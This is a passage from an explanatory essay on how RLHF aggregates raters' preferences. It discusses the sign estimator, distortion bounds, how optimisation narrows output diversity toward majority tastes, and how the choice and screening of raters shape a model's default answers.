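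Halpern and colleagues describe theorems showing that, in models where utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild conditions, to work out the whole mix of rater types. A developer could then pursue any goal that depends on that mix, including average utility. Letting raters pick the best of three answers can achieve something similar. Decision time, which takes no extra effort to collect, may also indicate strength of preference, since quick choices tend to be easy ones.

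A more direct approach is to ask raters for numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters reported their utilities and developers fitted scores to them by least squares, the scores would converge on each response's average utility. This approach requires one person's 7 to mean the same as another's. Comparisons are attractive partly because they avoid this requirement.

### The sign estimator

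If no method works for every population, one can still look for a method that works for the likely ones, as *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) does. It represents each rater as a list of weights on the features of an answer, such as how much the rater values brevity or warmth, and estimates the average of those lists.

They first show that when the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, the standard fit points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' lists, with each rater weighted by the average variance of his or her choices. A rater who picks *a* with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a rater who is torn and 0.0099 for one who is 99% sure. The standard fit therefore gives less weight to firm preferences, by a factor of about 25 in this case.

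Aouad and colleagues also say that, in the limit, the firmest raters have no influence on the fit. This looks too strong. A firmer rater also has larger numbers in their list, and under the normal assumption the discount shrinks only as fast as those numbers grow, so the rater's influence levels off at a ceiling. Similarly, the low-income students in the Pell Grant example always have exactly 20% of the votes.

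Their two-answer example has this form. Seventy per cent of users prefer one answer by a single unit, and 30% dislike it by a much larger amount. With β = 1, the 70% pick it 73% of the time, so it wins 51% of all comparisons even if the other 30% never pick it. The reward model therefore scores it higher, however much the 30% dislike it.

The sign estimator replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with one that depends only on whether the chosen answer scores above the rejected one. It is named for this use of the sign of the score difference without its size. The Bradley-Terry loss also depends on how confidently the scores predict each choice, so minimising it pushes the scores to reproduce the size of every majority.

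The sign estimator recovers the right order if raters' departures from the average are symmetric, so that for every rater who values something more than average by some amount, another values it less by the same amount. Under that assumption, two answers with equal average utility each win half of the comparisons, and raising one answer's average raises its win rate. The majority therefore prefers whichever answer has the higher average utility. The size of the majority also depends on how much raters differ from one another, so fitting one set of weights to those sizes may put some pairs in the wrong order. The sign estimator avoids this error because it uses only which answer the majority prefers.

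The bell-shaped spread of tastes that economists often assume when they model consumers is symmetric, but the spread is not symmetric when a small group has a great deal at stake. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of students are 2.2 units below the average and 20% are 8.8 above it. With a single pair of answers, the sign estimator can only favour the one that won more often, so at β = 1 it leaves the information out, as RLHF does. It also picks the same answer as RLHF in the 70 to 30 example. The method corrects errors that arise from combining many pairs, which is a different problem from a majority outvoting people who care more.

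Aouad and colleagues ran their test on simulated raters. They built 200 "digital twins", each a profile based on one American's answers to about 500 survey questions, and asked the language model GPT-4o-mini how likely each twin would be to prefer one answer over another. The answers came from about 44,000 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a list of feature weights to each twin's choices and treated the average of these lists as the truth.

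With 200,000 training comparisons, the standard fit pointed 63 degrees away from the true average, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. The sign estimator reduced this to 41 degrees. Disagreement with the average preference over the full set of pairs fell from about 12% to 8%. The twins' tastes did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates at least some departure from it. The sign estimator also did better than an algorithm that sorted raters into two, three or five groups and fitted a reward model to each, even though it does not need to know which rater made which choice.

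Standard fitting already agreed with the average twin on roughly seven pairs out of eight, but the twins did not differ much. On a given question, two twins' probabilities of preferring an answer were typically 10 percentage points apart. When the researchers exaggerated these differences, the sign estimator's advantage grew. Because a single language model played all 200 people, the twins may well be more alike than the people themselves, so the standard fit could do worse with real raters.

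### How much average utility RLHF can lose

No method can always find the answer with the highest average utility, so it helps to know how far short a method can fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where that ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average, while one with a distortion of 4 might achieve only a quarter of it.

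They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1. To fit the Pell Grant example to this scale, suppose the less useful reply is worth 0 to each student. The grant information is then worth 1 to each of the 20% of students who need it, an average of 0.20 across all students. The other content is worth 0.1 to each of the remaining 80%, an average of 0.08. A chatbot that always mentions the grant therefore provides 2.5 times the average utility of one that never does. This ratio depends on where zero is set. If even the less useful reply had some value to everyone, the same loss would be a smaller fraction of the total.

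With one comparison per rater, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. The reason is again the shape of the logistic curve. If one rater gets a full unit of utility from an answer, that raises its expected votes by at most half a vote above an even split. If many raters each get a tiny fraction of a unit, and the fractions add up to one, together they raise its expected votes by β/4. At β = 10 that is 2.5 votes against half a vote, so a group with small stakes can cancel out a group whose stakes are five times larger in total.

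The proof applies this principle to a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from the rest, while the majority gets a little from every answer except that one. The groups are sized so that each answer in any pair is preferred half the time. The minority's answer has the highest average utility by a factor of about β/2, but the recorded comparisons don't distinguish it from the others, so a method can do no better than pick an answer at random.

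The main bounds, for large β, are as follows:

| Method | Distortion when the model may change freely | Distortion when it must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most about β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per rater | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

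Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to RLHF that doesn't reduce preferences to a single score. It trains a model to give answers that are preferred at least half the time in comparisons with any other model's. In this analysis, its worst-case distortion is the lowest any method can guarantee, while DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. That corresponds to a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of about 2.34 for Nash learning, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. For RLHF without limits on change, the same β gives an upper bound of about 5.5. Both bounds grow without limit as β does, so neither provides a guarantee if raters never make mistakes. Voting theorists had already found that Borda count has infinite distortion when voters are perfectly consistent.

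The exponential result is the most damaging one for RLHF, and it relies on an unusual situation. An invented version of the construction has three answers and β = 10:

| Answer | Value to 2,499 raters in every 2,500 | Value to the remaining rater | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| *c* | 1 | 0 | almost 1 |

Suppose that *c* appears in the comparisons about 22,000 times as often as *a* or *b*. Then *a* and *b* are nearly always compared with *c*, and they nearly always lose. But *b* wins about 4.5 comparisons in 10,000, because a few rare raters love it, and *a* wins only about 3.2. The reward model therefore ranks *b* above *a*, although *a* is worth 250 times as much on average.

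This would do no harm if the tuned model could produce *c*. But suppose the starting model produces *a* and *b* half the time each and *c* almost never, and training may change it only enough to move all of its output to *a* or *b*. RLHF moves the output to *b*, and users get 0.0004 on average when they could have had 0.1 from *a*.

So the loss comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compared and the answers the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues say this, and they leave open what happens when the two match. They also show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if developers don't choose the two answers in each pair independently. They worry about this for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

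*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026), which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper, addresses the open question. It analyses a version of RLHF that clips rewards, limiting how large they can get. In what the paper calls a representative regime, distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model's output. When the two frequencies are the same for every answer, distortion is of order β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

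The mismatch in the three-answer example has to be extreme, because the factor of 250 appears only as the starting model's chance of giving *c* approaches zero. If the starting model gave *c* once in a million answers, RLHF could raise it to about 7% of the output within the same limit on change, and users would get more than 80% of the best attainable average. The example does not clip rewards, so it illustrates the role of the mismatch but does not test the newer theorem.

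In an ordinary training run, the starting model writes the answers that raters compare, so the two distributions should be close. They may differ greatly if a developer reuses comparisons of another model's answers. On the whole, the newer result removes the strongest theoretical reason to think that RLHF is much worse for the average user than alternative methods.

RLHF can still serve the average user badly. At β = 10, a distortion of order β allows users to get only a small fraction of what they could have had. In the Pell Grant example, RLHF would favour the reply without the information even if the two replies appeared equally often in the raters' comparisons and in the starting model's output. Nash learning would do the same, because that reply wins most of the comparisons.

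### The case against weighting by intensity

All of this treats average utility as the target, which is open to dispute. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half of the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would choose the first because nobody does badly. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, also ranks the first higher, since 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3. But Nash welfare still depends on how much people care, so one comparison per rater can't identify the better answer by that standard either.

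The more serious worry about counting intensity is that it would favour people with extreme preferences. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users are outraged by any biology answer that mentions evolution and lose 30 units each, while the other 95% gain 1 unit each from the mention. The average effect is 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, so a model that maximised average utility would stop mentioning evolution. In ordinary comparisons, answers that mention evolution would win 69% of the votes at β = 1 and 95% without noise, so the model would keep mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

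Weighting preferences by strength gives these objectors the same advantage as the low-income students, because each is a small group with a lot at stake that outweighs a large group with little. Most people would want to treat the two groups differently because the students need the information for themselves, while the objectors want to withhold it from everyone. Neither a comparison nor a utility score records that difference. Measuring intensity better won't settle which interests count, so a developer who wants to protect the students without giving the objectors a veto has to decide that separately.

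Counting intensity would also reward people for exaggerating it. Raters already have some incentive to misreport under Borda count, for example by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last. But comparisons limit how much a rater can gain, because each choice counts for at most one vote. If raters reported numbers and training maximised the average, anyone could gain influence by reporting minor annoyances as severe harms.

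Putting everyone on the same scale, with each person's worst answer at 0 and best at 1, is an obvious safeguard, but with only two answers it removes the strength of preference that the numbers were supposed to add. Each high-income student then loses 1 when the information about the grant is included and each low-income student gains 1, so including it is back to 20% support.

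## How a majority among raters becomes near-uniform output

The reward model does not record which raters preferred which answer, but its scores can still reflect how many preferred each. In the stain example, the gap of 1.39 points corresponds to an 80 to 20 split. Optimising for these scores can then remove the answer preferred by the 20% from the output almost entirely.

### What the KL coefficient does to a split

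Take the stain example again, but suppose the starting model gives the numbered steps and the two sentences equally often. The exact solution of the training objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), so after training the odds in favour of the steps are

exp(1.39 / λ) = 4^(1/λ).

At λ = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, and the tuned model gives the steps 80% of the time, which matches the split among raters. At λ = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, so it gives the steps 94% of the time. At λ = 0.1 they are about a million to one, and a user who wanted two sentences will in practice never see them.

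Smaller majorities go the same way, only more slowly. The cells below give the share of the tuned model's output that goes to answer *a*:

| Raters who prefer *a* | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | Practically all |

The last column is realistic, since *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used λ = 0.05 throughout, following earlier work on summaries. The table applies to such a run only if the reward model's scores keep their Bradley-Terry scale, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ.

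With no penalty, the best tuned model gives the top-scoring answer every time, even if the raters split 51 to 49. Xiao and colleagues call this result almost trivial in their 2024 paper on the algorithmic bias of RLHF, but it means any variety in the output has to come from the penalty.

Xiao and colleagues want the model to reproduce the raters' split only for prompts with no single correct answer. They also point out that λ can correct a badly scaled reward model. If the scores understate how far raters agree, a λ below 1 widens the gaps between them. But they say reward models typically overfit their training comparisons. Overfitting tends to exaggerate the gaps, which would call for a λ above 1.

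### Why a perfect reward model is not enough

Xiao and colleagues show that setting λ to 1 makes the tuned model match the raters' preferences only if the starting model has no leaning of its own. At λ = 1, the tuned model's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds, so any leaning in the starting model carries through, even if the reward model records the raters' preferences perfectly.

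Suppose the starting model gives the two sentences 99% of the time. At λ = 1, the raters' 4 to 1 preference for the steps only reduces those odds from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1, so the tuned model still gives the two sentences 96% of the time, though only 20% of raters prefer them. At λ = 0.1, it gives the steps 99.99% of the time. A λ of about 0.23 would give the steps 80% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer them, but a prompt with different starting odds would need a different value, and a training run normally uses one λ for every prompt.

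Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the tuned model virtually disregards a minority's preference. They derive it mainly from lopsided starting models, and add in an appendix that a small λ has the same effect. At λ = 0.1, an answer that more than 70% of raters prefer makes up over 99% of the output. In the example with 99% and λ = 1, though, the majority's favourite answer nearly disappears. Near-uniform output can therefore come from the starting model as well as from a majority of raters.

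Switching the penalty to another f-divergence, one of a broad family of measures of distance from the starting model, does not remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces it, but the training objective itself is still biased.

To see whether real starting models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues had two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write two answers to each prompt, then compared the probabilities each model assigned to its own two answers. The relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences between the same answers were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word pieces, and so shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer.

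This is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks, because the experiment compares exact texts, while users care about kinds of answer. A long answer can be worded in far more ways than a short one, so each wording is less probable. A model could give numbered steps and two-sentence replies equally often and still assign one particular two-sentence reply a million times the probability of one particular list of steps.

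### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues then ask which penalty would make the tuned model reproduce the raters' split. Write p_i for the tuned model's probability of giving answer i, r_i for that answer's score, and R for the unknown penalty or bonus. Training maximises the sum of p_i × (r_i + R(p_i)) over all answers. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the quantity

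r_i + R(p_i) + p_i R′(p_i)

is the same for every answer. Matching the raters means making p_i proportional to exp(r_i), in which case r_i equals log p_i plus a constant. Putting this into the condition shows that the derivative of p × R(p) must be −log p plus a constant, and integrating gives

R(p) = −log p + C₁ + C₂/p.

The constants don't affect which model scores best. C₁ adds the same amount whatever the model does, and C₂/p always averages to C₂ times the number of possible answers. The remaining term, −log p, is a bonus that is larger for rarer answers. Its average over the model's answers is the entropy, a standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads.

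In the stain example, the objective becomes p × ln 4 plus the entropy of a split between p and 1 − p. Its slope is ln 4 − ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.8 regardless of the starting model.

Dropping the starting model removes its bias, but also removes a constraint that kept the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the new bonus, its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable each next word is, was above 2,300, against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Llama-2-7B's perplexity was much closer to that of ordinary RLHF (7.15 against 5.48), although the model answered one prompt by repeating the word "thank". Meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the reward model has not learned to score all the meaningless ones low enough.

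They therefore tested a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus only to texts to which the starting model gives a high enough probability and keeps the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. They measured how closely the language model's preference between two answers to each test prompt matched the reward model's by computing the KL divergence between them.

| Model and method | Divergence from the reward model | Average length | Entropy |
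|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, ordinary RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 |

These are improvements of 29% and 41%, but the match is still poor. A divergence of 2.23 is equivalent to the language model always choosing an answer that the reward model gave an 11% chance, and 1.57 is equivalent to a 21% chance. The answers also more than doubled in length, and the reported entropy fell even though the method is designed to reward entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may reduce diversity by concentrating the model on likely texts.

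The method can still produce near-uniform output when an answer has many paraphrases, because it matches preferences over exact texts. Suppose there are ten wordings of the numbered steps, and raters prefer each to the two-sentence answer by 80 to 20. Each wording gets four times the weight of the two-sentence answer, so together the steps make up 40/41, or about 98%, of the output. The KL penalty handles paraphrases better because the ten wordings share the starting model's probability.

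A model that matches the raters' split exactly pleases fewer users than one that always gives the majority's answer. If 80 users in 100 want the steps and 20 want two sentences, a model that always gives the steps pleases 80. One that gives the steps 80% of the time and two sentences the rest of the time pleases 64 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, or 68 in all. The minority now gets its preferred answer one time in five instead of never, but only by chance, because the model's choice still doesn't depend on who is asking.

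### A shared taste for familiar text

Optimisation also magnifies a slight preference that nearly all raters share. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that raters have such a preference, a typicality bias toward familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that raters tend to favour answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the competing answers are matched on correctness.

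A simple formula shows what this would do. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters' scores include a bonus of α × log p₀(y | x), where p₀ is the starting model's probability and α is the strength of the taste for the familiar. Putting this bonus into the exact solution gives

p(y | x) proportional to p₀(y | x)^(1 + α/λ).

When α = 0, training doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally good answers. When α is positive, training raises their probabilities to a power above 1, so the likelier answer becomes even more likely. Suppose the starting model tells one joke 60% of the time and another 40%, and α is 0.5 (an invented value). Raters would choose the first, more familiar joke only 55% of the time, a barely noticeable preference. The tuned model would tell that joke 65% of the time at λ = 1, and 92% of the time at λ = 0.1, where the exponent is 6.

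Collecting more labels would not remove the bias, because it reflects what raters prefer, and even a perfectly estimated reward model would reproduce it. But answers matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. Text that a base model assigns high probability may also be clearer or more fluent, and a rater who prefers clear prose isn't showing a bias against novelty. How much of the effect comes from a taste for the familiar rather than ordinary quality depends on what else the comparison controls for.

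### What happens to diversity in training

The formulas describe an ideal end point, so the effect needs to be checked in trained models. Kirk and colleagues made the cleanest early comparison. They trained Llama 7B to imitate good summaries of Reddit posts, then applied RLHF to the result. The models before and after RLHF share their pretraining and imitation stages, so a difference between them comes from the preference stage.

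The researchers drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, all at the same sampling temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most likely words. They measured how much each set varied in its word sequences, in its meaning, and in how often sentences contradicted or implied one another. To compare meaning, they used sentence embeddings, which turn sentences into lists of numbers that are closer together when the meanings are similar. After RLHF, the summaries varied much less on the first two measures, but there was no meaningful difference on the third.

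RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. To test whether the reward model alone could explain this, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries from the imitation-trained model and used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring one. Across posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied as the imitation-trained model's on the word and meaning measures. The same reward model therefore led to less narrowing when the optimisation was gentler.

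One of their results does not fit the theory. Raising the KL coefficient should pull the tuned model back toward its more varied starting point, but it reduced the variety of summaries for a given post, along with their quality. Real training presumably doesn't settle on the exact solution, so the table above indicates which outputs training makes more common but doesn't predict their actual percentages.

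The finding also comes from short summaries. In initial tests on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity, though they suspect that their measures don't suit longer text. The RLHF models produced less diverse summaries but performed better than the imitation-trained models, including on kinds of input they had not trained on.

Imitation training can change a model's diversity, as can preference training. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* followed a series of models through a controlled pipeline and found that imitation and reward-based training had different effects on the spread of next-word predictions and on the variety of finished outputs. A comparison between a base model and a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of both stages.

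Imitation training does not always narrow the output either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines mode collapse as output that is less varied than its target, and reports that some models are instead too varied. Imitation training could move either kind of model toward its target. Any claim that a model is too uniform therefore needs a target, such as the range of answers people would give.

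### Do different models give the same answers?

The best-known evidence of sameness comes from comparing finished models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that users had asked a chatbot. They chose 100 of them, drew 50 answers to each from every model, and measured how similar the answers were using sentence embeddings. The main results cover 25 models.

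A model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers drawn at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. A sampling method designed to increase variety, run at a high temperature, still left 61% of pairs above 0.8, so cautious sampling doesn't fully explain the similarity. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

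These comparisons do not isolate the effect of preference training, because the models differ in pretraining data, imitation data and raters at the same time. Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities. Different companies' models could be similar because their raters have similar tastes, but they could also be similar if no raters had been involved.

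Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how similar models' outputs are. In Jiang and colleagues' most striking example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time, and their answers appear to fall into two groups, one built around a river and a smaller one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the answers with clustering and other methods, and had a language model label what each one compared time to. None of the methods supported a collapse into two groups.

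Schaeffer and colleagues also object to using the random pairs for comparison. Two slogans for a phone case will resemble each other more than a slogan and a poem, however original they are, because both are about phone cases. Jiang and colleagues do describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Using a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question, though some similarity remained. They do not claim to settle whether the hivemind is real.

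*Artificial Hivemind* also contains evidence, independent of that dispute, about merging raters' preferences. Jiang and colleagues gathered 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each example, to measure how far people disagreed. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when answers were similar in overall quality but divided the raters. A reward model can represent an even split by giving both answers the same score, so using a single score doesn't make this failure inevitable. In practice, reward models seem to learn poorly where tastes differ, and optimisation then magnifies any gap between the scores they give.

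### When the user supplies the text

Someone with an unusual taste can describe it in the prompt or, better still, show an example. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this, in which the prompt contains the user's own essay. They asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments. The students' own revisions served as a human comparison.

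The students' small changes went in many directions, while the models made larger changes that shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% when told generally to improve an essay, and still by 31% to 56% when told to make only minimal edits. When asked only to correct grammar, they sometimes changed the writer's conclusion. They also added emotional words, both positive and negative, and more analytical language, so the results were not bland in every respect.

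In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. The proportion of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who had the model write much of the text than among those without access. These heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how to use the model, so existing differences between participants may explain part of the heavy users' results.

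Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training for broad human approval may favour text that convinces most people, a written equivalent of clickbait. Their experiments can't test this because they used only finished models, with no version that lacked preference training. The essays do show that a model may keep to its defaults even when it is given a sample of the user's style and told not to change it.

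### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, uses a prompt to recover less common answers without retraining, which would be impossible if training had erased them. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities.

The probabilities may not be the important part of Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method performed about the same as or worse than a plain request to list many answers. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o scored 93% for coverage with the plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. The much smaller Llama 8B scored 92% and 89%. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that prompting reliably raised the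 measured diversity of answers.

Developers can also intervene in training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that keeps good but rare answers when selecting preference data, and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Users would then not have to ask, though a novel answer may not be one that any particular minority wants.

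Prompting can recover the missing answers, so the loss is less severe than the million-to-one odds suggest, at least in the cases tested. A user who asks for ten ways to treat the stain may well find the short one among them. But a user who asks once, and doesn't know a different kind of answer is available, still gets the default.

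## Who the raters are and what their choices record

A model's default answer depends on who compared the responses used to train it and what the developer asked them to judge. If RLHF serves the typical rater, it matters whether that rater resembles a typical user and whether the rater's choices record a preference at all.

### The people behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired their contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Nineteen of the roughly 40 answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Three quarters of respondents were under 35, and about half described themselves as Southeast Asian. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents and Americans 17%, which is only three or four people per country.

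Customers trying out OpenAI's models wrote about four fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group toward those employees' networks. More than 96% of the data was in English. The typical InstructGPT rater was therefore a young English-speaking contractor guessing what an early OpenAI customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say that this group doesn't represent everyone who will use the models, and they don't claim that raters, customers or researchers are the right source of preferences.

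The contractors' choices also reflected the judgement of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled borderline cases in a shared chat room. The paper therefore describes the model as aligned partly to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training data collection, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could choose different answers to the same prompt without changing their opinion of either answer.

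Instructions to raters can also make a model hedge in a way that looks like bland popular taste. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, then listed some possibilities, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. If so, the designers helped cause it, and a different mix of raters following the same instructions might have produced it too.

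Recruitment varied between projects even within OpenAI. For WebGPT, an earlier model that cited web pages in its answers, contractors usually had at least an undergraduate degree. They worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial, and spent about ten minutes on each comparison.

### What screening removes

Before hiring raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers labelled some material themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them, both in ranking answers and in flagging sensitive text. They used a loose cutoff of 75% on each. They also graded candidates' own replies to sensitive prompts. Because the researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, they asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the same kind of screening and adds that researchers sometimes select high-agreement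 raters as "super raters".

A screen like this can remove a minority before reward model training begins. Suppose the researchers in the stain example like numbered steps, and a candidate who likes short answers agrees with them on 90% of the test items where length doesn't affect the choice. If the candidate's preference for short answers leads them to make the opposite choice on more than one test item in six, their total agreement falls below the 75% cutoff. A developer who enforced the cutoff strictly would reject every such candidate. The 80 to 20 split would become unanimous, and no voting rule could protect the 20% because the data wouldn't include their votes.

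Even if half of the 20 pass the screen, the split becomes 80 to 10 and the score gap rises from 1.39 to 2.08 points. At λ = 0.5, the reward's push toward the steps grows from a factor of 16 to a factor of 64. People whose unusual preference rarely matters would pass easily, so the screen is most likely to exclude those who differ from the designers on many questions.

The evidence that this happened at OpenAI is weak. Ouyang and colleagues also hired unscreened raters from the same two companies, and these raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened team. Screening evidently did not make the team more uniform than other contractors available to OpenAI. But both groups came from the same narrow labour market, and neither figure measures how the rejected candidates would have chosen. A strict cutoff might even have excluded some researchers, since researchers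 on an earlier OpenAI project on summaries agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

An agreement rate also doesn't show how large the minority is on each comparison. Two raters drawn at random would agree about 73% of the time if every comparison split 84 to 16, but also if raters were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. Even if every comparison split 84 to 16, the 16% could be the same people every time or different people. To find out, a developer needs several labels per comparison and a record of who gave each one. Outside researchers cannot count on having that record, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that they usually also lack information on workload and on what a rater had seen earlier.

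Anthropic recruited differently in 2022, according to Coyne (2026) in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. It chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor, and it largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The researchers hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But they kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks made the workers' judgements less independent.

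### Whether favouring the majority is a fault

Coyne uses such contrasts to distinguish three roles that raters can have, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Whether it is wrong to favour the majority depends on which role the raters have.

In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case. The target is the designers' view, so disagreement among raters is error, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to reduce it. Screening raters for agreement also makes sense, and the designers can overrule them at any time. Coyne places InstructGPT in this role. A user with a minority taste can still object to what the designers wanted, but can't complain that the raters' vote was unfair, since the vote was only a way to predict the designers' judgments.

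In the evidence role, raters know something the designers don't. If the question is factual, such as whether a medicine dose is correct, a majority can be more reliable than any one person. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time and err independently give a correct majority 84% of the time. The calculation fails if they share a misconception or if only a few have the relevant knowledge. Coyne points out that people outside a group may fail to anticipate how a decision will harm it. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example know best what the information is worth to them, so outvoting them discards the best evidence available.

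Raters can also give evidence about what a community thinks, for example whether a word is offensive. If 20% of the community find the word offensive, a majority label of "not offensive" is the wrong summary because it leaves them out. Coyne therefore recommends drawing raters from a pool that represents the community and passing the share who hold each view on to the reward model. The reward model's score gap can preserve that share, so on this account the minority view may be lost later, during optimisation.

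In the authority role, raters decide on behalf of the public, and their decision gives developers a reason to comply even if they disagree with it. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature. Losing a vote in a legislature is not an injustice in itself, particularly if the losers have other chances to be in the majority. However, raters have this authority only if the developer selects them at random or otherwise makes them representative, and also accepts their authority. Contractors chosen for agreeing with the company do not qualify. The comparison also works less well as a justification for outvoting a user whose tastes in tone, length and format all lose, since that person is rarely in the majority.

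Coyne doesn't think raters should have the same role for every question. He would treat a model's tone as the designers' decision, offensiveness as a matter of community standards, and medical accuracy as a matter of fact. He thinks raters should have the authority to decide whether the model takes a stance on a politically controversial question.

Coyne argues that designers have no moral need to consult anyone about style, because the product is theirs. The stain example is about style, so on his view the people who wanted two sentences have not been wronged, which complicates the usual complaint about bland models. But his argument shows only that the developer may choose, and a permissible choice can still leave a fifth of users with worse answers than they could have had.

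He uses "majoritarian collapse" for cases where neglecting a minority is ethically wrong. He thinks it occurs when a question calls for community standards or representative authority, but designers use methods suited to extension, such as removing outliers as noise. A better voting rule alone can't fix this, because much of the damage happens when developers select and instruct raters.

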